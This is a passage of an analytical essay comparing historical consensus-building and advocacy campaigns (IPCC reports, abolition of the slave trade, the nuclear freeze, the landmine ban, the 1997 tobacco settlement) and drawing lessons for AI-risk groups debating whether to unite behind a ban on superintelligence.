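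The procedure is slow, but it ends with oil exporters and low-lying islands accepting the same sentences, and a government can't easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates approved. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over one adjective before agreeing that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had resisted stronger wording.

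Governments can also remove material from a summary. In 2014 they cut several figures from one summary because some countries feared others would use them against them in treaty negotiations. The figures, which showed emissions by countries' income group, stayed in the underlying report. An approved summary is therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to accept, but the report's chapters are a better guide to what the scientists thought.

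IPCC reports use graded terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A scientist who puts a probability at 70% and one who puts it at 95% can both accept "likely", because it sets only a minimum.

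The scale also lets authors strengthen a claim as evidence improves. In 2001 the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It rated human responsibility for most of the warming "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

Critics object that a text everyone accepts tends to leave out the extreme possibilities. The standard example is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. Its summary gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across its scenarios. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so a quick reader might have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

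But the two ranges didn't cover the same things. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster into the sea. No model could predict how this would develop, so the IPCC left any future acceleration out of the range. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (Science, 2007) that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to give too little attention to such possibilities, and that policymakers needed to hear about them.

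A common statement can leave out a serious risk without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten scientists all expect the sea to rise by about half a metre. Two of them also see a 10% chance of a two-metre rise, which the other eight consider impossible. Their estimates of that chance average 2%, which would matter a great deal to an engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century. A statement limited to what all ten believe would give her the half-metre estimate but omit the chance of a two-metre rise.

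In its defence, the 2007 summary stated the gap openly. It said that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and that it gave no upper bound because some effects were too poorly understood. It added that if faster ice flow grew in step with temperature, the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres. A worst case with no model behind it might have damaged the report's credibility.

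That is a fair defence of the authors' honesty but a weaker one of the format, because people repeat a range and forget its caveats. The 2021 report changed the format by giving a likely range and adding that a rise approaching two metres by 2100, under very high emissions, couldn't be ruled out. A consensus statement can therefore include an extreme outcome if everyone agrees that it is possible and that nobody knows its probability. The International AI Safety Report does something similar when it records experts' disagreement about loss of control.

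### What the cases share, and the failures they leave out

These scientists and negotiators all found ways to agree on a text while still disagreeing on some points. Russell used footnotes, the biologists used levels of containment, the ozone negotiators used scheduled revisions and the IPCC uses graded language. In each case, a small group wrote a draft before a larger one argued over it. The decision rules ranged from a show of hands to the consent of every government, so no single rule seems necessary.

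The scientists also left out the subjects most likely to divide them. The manifesto made a frightening claim and a request too general to enforce, much like the 22-word statement on extinction. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on detailed precautions without settling how large the danger was. For AI-risk groups, following these examples would mean choosing, at least at first, between agreeing on the danger and agreeing on what to do about it.

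None of the four is a good precedent for persuading an industry to give up its central aim permanently. Asilomar allowed nearly all the research to resume, and the CFC producers could sell something else. Russell and his co-signers asked governments for a large and permanent sacrifice, but the governments refused. A company that exists to build superintelligence would lose much more from a permanent ban on it than the biologists lost by having to use air locks and showers.

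These cases are also famous because they produced a text, and two of them because the outcome was so good. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 67-page study in which Katja Grace checked whether the usual success story about Asilomar was true. Such checks are worth doing, but even a perfect account of one success can't show how often the same methods fail.

Other efforts by scientists in the same circles failed. Rotblat describes a report that scientists on the atomic bomb project sent to the American Secretary of War in June 1945, urging him not to use the bomb against civilians. The scientists had agreed on a text but were ignored. He also describes the Atomic Scientists' Association in Britain, whose vice-presidents were close to the government. Once Britain had decided to build its own nuclear weapons, they in effect vetoed any statement against such weapons, so the association could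 no longer issue one. It dissolved in 1959.

In the ozone negotiations, many of the governments that agreed on cuts in 1987 had failed to do so in 1985. Comparing those two dates is more informative than comparing Montreal with Asilomar, because the chemicals and most of the participants stayed the same. Success also depends on what one measures. The IPCC has produced consensus reports for more than three decades, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions are far higher than when it began.

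A fairer test would also count failed attempts at a joint statement, but these are hard to find. The British veto is known partly because Rotblat, who was on the losing side, wrote about it more than 40 years later.

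## Campaigns that united behind one demand, and one that split

Russell and Einstein could warn of nuclear war without proposing a law to prevent it, but a campaign for a law or treaty has to decide what to demand, even if its members want different things. The British campaign against the slave trade, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze and the international campaign against landmines each settled on one demand. But American health groups split in 1997 over whether to accept a deal with the tobacco companies.

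### The slave trade before slavery

On 22 May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printer's shop and formed a committee against the slave trade. British ships were carrying tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic each year, and British colonists in the Caribbean held several hundred thousand people in slavery. The committee had to decide whether to campaign against the trade, slavery itself, or both.

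Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, gave their reasons in his 1808 history of the campaign. They feared that if they asked for both, they would get neither. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate British trade, but its right to interfere inside colonies with their own legislatures was less clear. A demand for emancipation would also let slaveholders present themselves as defenders of property.

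They also expected that ending the trade would eventually end slavery. Planters bought captives to replace the people who died on their estates. The committee reasoned that if planters couldn't buy more captives, they would have to treat people better, and slavery would gradually give way to free labour. Granville Sharp, who chaired the committee, thought it was wrong to leave slavery out. His colleagues outvoted him, but he stayed on as chairman.

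In 1792 the campaign sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, an enormous number for the time. But war with France and the slave revolt in what is now Haiti made many politicians wary of reform, and the Act that abolished the British slave trade became law only on 25 March 1807. The Act that abolished slavery in most of the empire followed on 28 August 1833 and took effect a year later.

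The main drawback of the committee's choice was the 26-year gap between the Acts. Planters did not move towards emancipation when the supply of captives stopped. In most of the sugar colonies, deaths continued to outnumber births, and the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834. Abolitionists had also spent years assuring Parliament that they weren't asking for emancipation. When they did ask for it in the 1820s, they had to build a new campaign, which they won after a large revolt in Jamaica and the reform of Parliament.

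Nobody can tell whether Sharp's approach would have freed people sooner, since a broader demand in 1787 might have failed completely. The slave trade did end before slavery, but ending it didn't lead to emancipation in the way the committee had predicted. An AI-risk group that supports safety tests as a step towards a ban is making a similar prediction that the tests will lead to one.

### A nuclear freeze for arms controllers and disarmers

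Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a complete nuclear test ban had stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg first suggested the groups unite behind two aims, a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad. In December she dropped the second aim and urged them to call for a freeze by both superpowers, because she thought most Americans would then agree. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be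 "simple, effective and bilateral".

In April 1980 she and three peace groups published the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Arms controllers, who wanted a stable balance between the superpowers, could support this because it kept the existing balance. Disarmers, who wanted to get rid of the weapons, could support it because nobody can reduce a stockpile while adding to it. A former CIA director endorsed the proposal, as did Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel prize for his campaign against nuclear tests.

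The two kinds of supporter met at a national conference in Washington in March 1981. According to the historian Bradford Martin, in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, some wanted the freeze for its own sake, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first battle against militarism in general. A campaign against militarism would have to talk about American interventions in poor countries, which might drive away mainstream supporters. The attendees decided to talk about the freeze and little else. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast.

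Campaigners in California narrowed the demand further. Their ballot measure originally proposed moving money from nuclear weapons to social needs. The businessman Harold Willens, who was paying for much of the campaign, had that clause removed after polls suggested it could lose them nearly 10% of voters. The measure passed by 52% to 48%, so if the polls were right, it would have failed with the clause. Yet the movement's largest rally, which drew between 750,000 and a million people in New York on 12 June 1982, had combined the two ideas in its slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs".

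Freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them that year. In polls, about 72% of Americans supported a freeze. But Martin cites a *New York Times* and CBS poll in which opinion roughly reversed if the freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. The obvious attack for opponents was therefore to argue that the Soviet Union was already ahead.

### The arguments inside the movement

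Robert Benford studied the movement's internal disputes through fieldwork among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. The groups agreed that nuclear war was a terrible danger but argued bitterly about its main cause. According to Benford and Snow, the proposed causes included moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, and one or both of the superpowers. *The Role of Ideas*, a course text on social movements, describes a split between those who wanted to focus on underlying causes, such as the power of weapons makers, and those who wanted to focus on the politicians and policies of the day.

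The Austin groups also argued about remedies and about how to present their case so that more people would join, as did the national campaign. Forsberg disagreed about the remedy with people who wanted only a freeze. Willens objected to the spending clause because he thought voters would dislike it, which he could believe without wanting the Pentagon to keep the money.

People with different views about blame could campaign together for the freeze because it applied equally to both superpowers and didn't require anyone to condemn capitalism or communism. Benford found that disputes were still a constant part of the movement in Austin, and that they affected which groups worked together and how activists saw themselves. He concluded that the disputes did some harm and some good. His work is good evidence that people can share a demand and still quarrel a great deal, but a study of one city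 can't establish whether a more harmonious movement would have achieved more.

### How politicians took over the freeze

In March 1982 the senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a resolution for a nuclear freeze. The next month the Federation of American Scientists told its members that the Reagan administration had complained about the proposal so much that it was now politically unable to "adopt and co-opt the Freeze" (FAS 1982). This was true of the original proposal, but opponents could still use the word "freeze" for a different one. Some conservatives proposed a freeze that would begin only after large reductions had made the two sides equal, which activists called the "phony freeze".

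David Cortright, who ran the disarmament group SANE at the time, recalls that the resolution in the House of Representatives grew from 16 lines to 152 in 15 months. The House passed it on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The final text, as summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), asked negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but also to decide "when and how" to achieve one. The United States could keep modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one.

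Just before the vote, Reagan's supporters added a condition that any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan welcomed the amendment the next day. Leon Panetta, a Democrat from California, told colleagues that whether you were a hawk or a dove, you could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". By then the freeze was close to what Critch calls a conflationary alliance.

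On 24 May the House approved money for the new MX nuclear missile by 239 votes to 186, as Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983) records. The majorities for the freeze and the missile add up to 517, and the House has 435 seats, so at least roughly 80 members voted for the freeze and, three weeks later, for the missile. The Senate never passed the freeze resolution, which wouldn't have bound the president anyway.

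Reagan also took up some of the movement's themes. From April 1982 he often said that nobody could win a nuclear war. In March 1983 he proposed a missile shield, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", and said it might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete.

In *How to Save the World*, Meyer explains what happened next by arguing that movements generally grow around demands simple enough for a placard and shrink when governments seem to be managing the problem, even if they haven't solved it. People who had marched because Reagan's officials talked about winning a nuclear war could now feel reassured, while disarmers still had reason to march but fewer people to march with. The media lost interest after 1983, Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

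Martin blames the narrow demand for some of this. He argues that because campaigners had avoided talking about militarism, politicians could adopt the word "freeze" without the reasons for it. He also thinks the movement needed a more militant wing to push politicians into concessions. But he accepts that the narrow demand also attracted the mainstream supporters who got politicians' attention.

As the movement shrank, its messages changed. Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, compared surveys of American peace organisations from 1988 and 1992 and found that they had moved from proposals like the freeze to broader, more radical ones about global interdependence. They think such messages help an organisation survive between surges of public interest. A group may therefore adopt a radical message because its moderate supporters have already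 left, and an observer could easily conclude that they left because of the message.

Wittner considers the freeze a success in the long run. By the early 1990s the superpowers had stopped nuclear tests and were reducing their arsenals, and he credits pressure from the freeze and similar movements abroad. He goes too far when he writes that they had also stopped deploying nuclear weapons, since the United States was still putting new Trident missiles on submarines. Cortright points out that Reagan's change of tone began before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so Gorbachev can't have caused it. The movement therefore quite plausibly influenced Reagan's rhetoric. Its contribution to the later treaties is much harder to judge, because they also depended on Gorbachev and on a failing Soviet economy.

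### A ban on landmines without exceptions

In October 1992 six organisations launched a campaign for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on or near them. The founders included doctors, mine clearers, human rights investigators and American veterans of the Vietnam War. They wanted governments to stop using, making, storing and trading these mines, and to pay for clearance and the care of victims. The campaign did not cover anti-tank mines or cluster bombs, although some of the founders later campaigned against cluster bombs too.

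People with little else in common could support a ban on landmines, and they didn't have to oppose war in general to do so. A surgeon might support it because she had amputated children's legs, and a development agency because farmers couldn't use their fields. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

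Jody Williams coordinated the campaign, at first mainly by telephone and fax, and no central office could give orders to members. A group joined by endorsing the call for a ban and chose its own methods. By 1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member groups in about 60 countries.

The campaign also found governments willing to work around the opponents of a ban. Talks under a United Nations convention on weapons required consensus, and in May 1996 they produced only restrictions on mines. In October Canada hosted the governments that wanted to go further, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty within 14 months. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could decide disputed points.

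At those negotiations the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and for a delay before the treaty applied to it. The campaign opposed all exceptions, and most governments agreed with it. The United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign. In December 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out, so the treaty didn't cover the largest stockpiles.

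The treaty probably still saved many lives. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although some wars had also ended. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

A treaty on superintelligence joined only by a similar group of willing countries would achieve much less than a ban on mines. A country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer, whatever its neighbours do. But if 122 countries banned superintelligence and the United States and China didn't, the companies most likely to build it could carry on as before.

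### What to give the tobacco companies

By 1997 American health groups agreed that smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, and tobacco companies' internal documents had shown that the companies had long known about the danger. Most states were suing the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Schwartz, reviewing a book on this period by the campaigner Michael Pertschuk, recalls that the movement seemed close to its greatest victory.

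On 3 April the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds secretly met state attorneys general, trial lawyers and Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids at a hotel near Washington. Lonnie Bristow, a former president of the American Medical Association, joined the talks later. According to Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, colleagues had begged both Myers and Bristow to stay out.

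In June the negotiators announced a settlement worth $368.5 billion. The companies would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on their advertising. In return, the deal would end the states' lawsuits, cap what the companies paid out each year, and prevent class actions, in which many smokers sue together. Only Congress could give the companies that protection, so the settlement needed a law.

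Myers admitted that the deal had flaws but thought it was the best chance to reduce smoking among children. Its supporters could point out that lawsuits take years and that juries had hardly ever made a tobacco company pay. The companies' consent was also valuable, because if Congress imposed advertising limits without it, courts might strike them down for violating free speech.

Opponents thought the health groups were trading away their most effective tool, lawsuits. Lawsuits had exposed the secret documents and forced the companies to negotiate, and future ones might achieve more. Opponents also doubted that Myers had any right to bargain on behalf of smokers and their families. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a later critique of deals with the industry, describes a precedent in the 1965 law that put health warnings on cigarette packets but also barred states and cities from regulating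 cigarette advertising. The companies went on to use the warnings as a defence in court.

People who agreed about cigarettes could still disagree about the deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone expects the settlement to prevent 300,000 early deaths. If the health groups refuse it and the lawsuits go well, the companies will accept a tougher law that prevents 600,000. If the lawsuits go badly, a weak law will prevent only 100,000. Someone who gives the lawsuits a 50% chance of going well expects refusal to prevent 350,000 deaths, so she rejects the deal. A colleague who gives them a 30% chance expects refusal to prevent 250,000, so he accepts it. They disagree about the lawsuits' chances, so what they know about cancer or nicotine would not settle the argument.

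The groups formed rival coalitions. The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association joined Myers's organisation in one that focused on passing a strong law and was willing to discuss protection for the companies. The American Lung Association joined another that opposed any protection. Stanton Glantz, a researcher who had published some of the secret documents and opposed the settlement, told Multinational Monitor (1998) that the fight had been very divisive and had drained the movement.

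### Why the tobacco bill failed

Senator John McCain, a Republican, turned the settlement into a much tougher bill. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), which opposed both versions, put the companies' payments at $516 billion over 25 years and the annual cap on liability at $6.5 billion. The bill would also raise the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack. In April 1998 the companies decided they were giving up more than they were getting. They withdrew their support and paid for advertisements attacking the bill as a tax on ordinary people.

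On 21 May the Senate voted 61 to 37 against keeping the liability cap. California Healthline's *Senate Strips Big Tobacco Liability Provisions* reports that 37 Republicans and 24 Democrats made up the majority, and that some senators switched sides once they saw the cap would fail. John Kerry, who supported the bill, complained that some who voted to remove the cap wanted to kill the whole bill. A senator could vote against helping tobacco companies and, with the same vote, make them less likely to accept the law.

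Senators also attached unrelated measures to the bill. Media Awareness Project's *Senate Kills Tobacco Bill After Fierce Debate* lists a tax cut for married couples, measures against illegal drugs and a limit on lawyers' fees. On 17 June a motion to end debate received 57 votes to 42, short of the 60 it needed. A second vote sent the bill back to committee, and it went no further. Media Awareness Project's *Effort To Revive Tobacco Bill Fails* attributes the final decision to Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, who had consulted his colleagues that morning.

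Myers blamed the companies' campaign contributions. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 1998) alleged that the industry had promised advertisements supporting senators who voted to block the bill.

The division among health groups probably hurt the bill by making the liability cap harder to defend, but it can't fully explain why the bill failed. The companies had abandoned the bill before the Senate removed the cap, and the Republican leaders of the House wanted a much weaker law. A united movement might have won three more votes in the Senate and still lost in the House.

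In November 1998, 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion and some limits on marketing. The agreement gave the FDA no power over tobacco, which Congress granted only in 2009. But individual smokers could still sue, as the opponents had wanted. According to Blackwell's synopsis of Pertschuk's book, many public health experts now regard the failure as a historic missed opportunity, but a publisher's description is weak evidence of what experts think. Teenage smoking also fell sharply without the law, from about 36% of high school students in 1997 to about 20% in 2009.

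### Whether the other campaigns faced the same choice

The health groups had a common enemy and agreed on the facts, but they split when somebody offered them part of what they wanted in return for giving something up. The other three campaigns may have held together partly because nobody made them a similar offer, or because they were in a position to refuse one.

For most of its history, the campaign against the slave trade received no serious offer that could divide it. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the trade "gradually", a word that many abolitionists hated. They never had to decide whether to accept gradual abolition, because the House of Lords let the proposal lapse. A serious offer came in 1833, when the government proposed £20 million in compensation for slaveholders and several years of forced "apprenticeship" for the people they had enslaved. Thomas Fowell Buxton,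 who led the abolitionists in Parliament, accepted compensation to get the law passed. Other abolitionists were furious that the money would go to the slaveholders. People who had campaigned together for years divided over the terms, much as the health groups did.

Congress made the freeze movement a smaller concession by adopting its slogan without most of the content. Campaigners who wanted public recognition could count the House vote as a victory, but it gave nothing to those who wanted fewer weapons.

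The landmine campaign is the best counterexample. The United States, the world's strongest military power, offered to sign the treaty in exchange for some exceptions, and the campaign stayed united in refusing. One reason is that the friendly governments could finish the treaty without the United States. The health groups, by contrast, couldn't get FDA regulation without Congress, and many of them thought they couldn't get strict advertising limits without the companies' agreement. A compromise seems more likely to split a coalition when the people offering it can block the alternatives.

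On that point the AI campaign resembles the tobacco campaign more than the landmine campaign, because AI-risk groups could not get a federal regulator without Congress. If Congress offered a regulator in exchange for overriding state laws or protecting companies from lawsuits, the groups would have to guess, as the health groups did, whether refusing would lead to a better law or no law.

### Speed, victims and uncertainty

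| Campaign | Time it took | Victims people could see | Main technical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and slavery | 20 years to the first Act, 46 to the second | Enslaved people, including former captives who spoke and wrote in Britain | Little about the harm, more about the economic effects of abolition |
| Nuclear freeze | 3 years from the *Call* to the House vote | Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but none of the war people feared | Which side was ahead, and whether inspectors could detect cheating |
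| Landmines | 5 years to the treaty | Thousands of people injured each year | Little |
| Tobacco | 12 years from the settlement to FDA regulation | Smokers with cancer and heart disease | Little about the harm, more about what courts would do |

People who fear superintelligence often expect it within a decade, and some within a few years. If they are right, they can't count on having the 26 years that separated the two British Acts. The landmine campaign was fast enough, but it asked governments to give up an old weapon that many of their officers considered dispensable. Superintelligence, by contrast, is what several companies regard as their most valuable future product.

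Superintelligence has no victims yet, so campaigners for a ban cannot point to people it has harmed. Campaigners against the slave trade could hand out a diagram of people packed into a ship, and campaigners against landmines could bring survivors to meet diplomats. People harmed by existing AI can testify, but their testimony may help campaigns for safer chatbots or fairer software more than a campaign to ban superintelligence.

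The nuclear freeze is the closest match because its supporters also feared a catastrophe that hadn't happened, but they knew what a nuclear weapon was and what it had done to two cities. Inspectors could count missiles, and satellites could photograph their silos. A freeze on superintelligence would require defining a system that nobody has built and verifying that nobody is building it in data centres that also run ordinary software. Those details would give legislators even more room to rewrite the demand than the House had in 1983.

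## The dispute over whether to have one message

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want to unite everyone behind one narrow demand, while others want a broad platform that includes jobs and children's safety. This disagreement divides even Tegmark's Camp B, whose members all want to stop superintelligence. Campaigners for the nuclear freeze faced a similar choice. They kept quiet about militarism to win mainstream supporters, and politicians then took over their slogan. Anton Leicht thinks AI-risk groups should stop trying to look like one movement.

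### A ban on superintelligence and nothing else

Some people have urged Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well as superintelligence, because "anti-AI" would be a simpler message. They refuse in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a coalition against superintelligence that includes people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They think the coalition wouldn't survive if members first had to agree on a long list of related questions. They encourage people who care about those questions to campaign on them separately.

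Their model is the Cold War, when East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat and cooperated to prevent it. The two sides set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because leaders on both sides already believed a nuclear war would be a disaster for them. Most people don't think of AI as an extinction risk unless someone mentions it. An illustrator who is losing work to today's image generators would see no benefit in a ban on superintelligence unless she also feared what superintelligence would do.

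PauseAI's American branch has tried to solve this problem. Felix de Simone, its organising director, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Unions and churches signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but its prohibition on superintelligence was only one of 33 principles, so they might not have signed for that alone.

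Another possibility is that few people have heard the argument. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most lawmakers and members of the public don't know about the risk of extinction. He devised a plan for ControlAI, a British campaign group, to approach lawmakers directly. He complains that policy organisations worry about respectability because they assume the hard part is persuading people, when they haven't yet told people about the risk.

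ControlAI's experience on YouTube suggests that reaching people is an obstacle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the group's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. The collaboration shows one way to get an audience, but the view counts don't show how many viewers believed the warning or acted on it.

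### Jobs, children and data centres

John Sherman's main worry is extinction, but he thinks campaigners "have to take side roads" to get people to act on it. He wants them to seek out towns fighting data centres and parents anxious about their children. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls such concerns the "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody.

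McCoy's argument to Transformer was more about power than persuasion. He argued that AI-risk groups can't match the industry's money and influence, so they need allies with large memberships. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most. McCoy expects that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result.

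Other supporters of a broad platform think it is also fairer. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a training programme for video creators, doubts that a movement would find a solution that benefits people like him if they have no voice in it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends going to unions and churches and talking to people there as equals. It suggests that opposition to concentrated power could unite them even if their reasons don't fully overlap.

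There is mixed evidence on whether a platform about jobs would bring people in. Message tests in 2025 and 2026 found that messages about job losses mobilised people more than messages about extinction. But *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, but they made people less likely to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Jobs could be a better subject than extinction and still discourage people from acting once politicians start arguing about it.

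Allies on AI may back opposing candidates in elections. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a Democratic primary in North Carolina in which Sanders endorsed the challenger, Nida Allam. A political fund led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

### What allies might bargain away

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht (2026) uses the bill to explain why he expects catastrophic risk to lose out in a broad coalition. He argues that such a bill could pass only if groups worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction combined their votes, and that nearly all the other causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. He therefore expects safety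 advocates to lose the parts they care about when the details are negotiated, such as export controls or limits on the AI that companies use internally.

He also expects politicians to take a domestic victory before an election and put off an international treaty. He thinks a domestic bill without a treaty would be worse than no bill, because chips, money and researchers would move abroad, beyond democratic control.

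The bill is a partial counterexample. It would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard humanity against existential risks, as noted in the discussion around *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. Yudkowsky may have influenced this. He writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that when people asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added an export provision.

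Leicht knew about the export controls and thought supply chains would shift to get around them. His prediction also concerns bills that are close to passing, and introducing a bill requires few concessions. A fair test would compare a bill's text at introduction with its text after negotiations to see whose clauses were dropped.

Leicht and Yudkowsky agree that a ban in one country would fail. Yudkowsky concludes that campaigners must demand a treaty. Leicht thinks a treaty is so far off that campaigners would get only a domestic ban, so they shouldn't ask for a pause. He would start with transparency rules, then add independent audits, then narrow regulations for whatever problems the audits find. He also thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with several competing companies in democracies in the lead. People who expect this development to end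 in extinction have much less to lose by disrupting it.

Allies may also want policies that don't help. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm a joint movement, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call residents' concerns legitimate but worry that data centres distract from the power of the companies. Yudkowsky also thinks local opposition to data centres misses the main danger, but for him that danger is superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects.

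Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), adds that a popular movement can't easily change its demand, because its members joined to support it and would feel betrayed if the movement dropped it. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. A ban on superintelligence stays workable for longer than a limit tied to one model, though its vagueness also makes it harder to write into law.

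### Separate organisations with separate messages

Leicht would rather have many organisations with different politics, subjects and methods. A group that wants to ally with displaced workers has to sound sceptical of technology and favour restrictive labour laws, which might put off the security officials who would write the rules after an AI-assisted attack. Leicht argues that with separate groups, the field could pursue both alliances. An openly Republican group could take part in the party's planning and see its staff appointed to government jobs, which a bipartisan group can seldom do. His example of a good narrow organisation is Encode, which speaks for young people and has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

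His argument about risk is that organisations seen as one movement pool their risks. Suppose ten organisations each have a 5% chance of a serious scandal in a given year, and the scandals are independent. If the public sees them as one movement, each has a 40% chance of being hurt by at least one scandal that year, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. If the public can tell them apart, each faces only its own 5%, but they also don't share the credit when one of them succeeds.

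He also wants some experts to report only what leading scientists agree on, roughly as the IPCC does, and to leave lobbying to others. Opponents have easily dismissed scientists who work closely with campaign groups as biased. The same people may do both jobs even when the documents are separate. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and also signs campaign statements.

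The separation also has to be genuine, as Leicht himself says. One reader suggested that a small organisation could present itself as highly conservative while its staff stayed in touch with colleagues on the other side. If a journalist found out, the organisation would probably lose the trust it was created to win. *The current AI strategic landscape* mentions ideas for getting right-wingers interested in AI safety, but rejects pretending to share their politics. Shared funders are another difficulty, since Leicht reports that Trump administration officials already watch where safety groups get their money.

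Separate groups will sometimes ask legislators for conflicting things. Leicht thinks open disagreement earns credibility, presumably because it shows that the groups haven't agreed in advance on what to say. That seems right when the requests are compatible. If one group asks for audits and another for whistleblower protection, a legislator can put both in the same bill.

Having different messages is harder when one group asks for a ban and another says the ban would be a disaster, because a legislator who wants to do nothing can quote each against the other. Leicht noted that moderate Democrats attacked the data centre moratorium within hours, one calling it "idiocy", and he expects condemning it to become an easy way for politicians to show they aren't against technology. Groups that want audits could condemn it too and perhaps get their audits, but they would make a ban harder to propose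 later.

All of this depends on whether legislators can tell the groups apart. Researchers could find out by giving congressional staff a list of organisations and asking what each one wants. If most couldn't say, a dispute between two groups would look to them like confusion in one movement.

### Whether caveats wasted the book's moment

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and got a lot of attention. Some people who welcomed the book complain that the AI-risk community then wasted the opportunity. They say their colleagues should have repeated the alarm, but instead explained that matters weren't so simple and described futures that turn out well. In their view, this left the public thinking the subject was too complicated to worry about. They would rather shock people first and add the details later.

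Others in the community reply that the policies most likely to help are drastic, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or an agreement with China to pause. They think officials and voters will accept these only if they understand the situation fairly accurately. A frightened public with a vague idea of the danger might demand something else.

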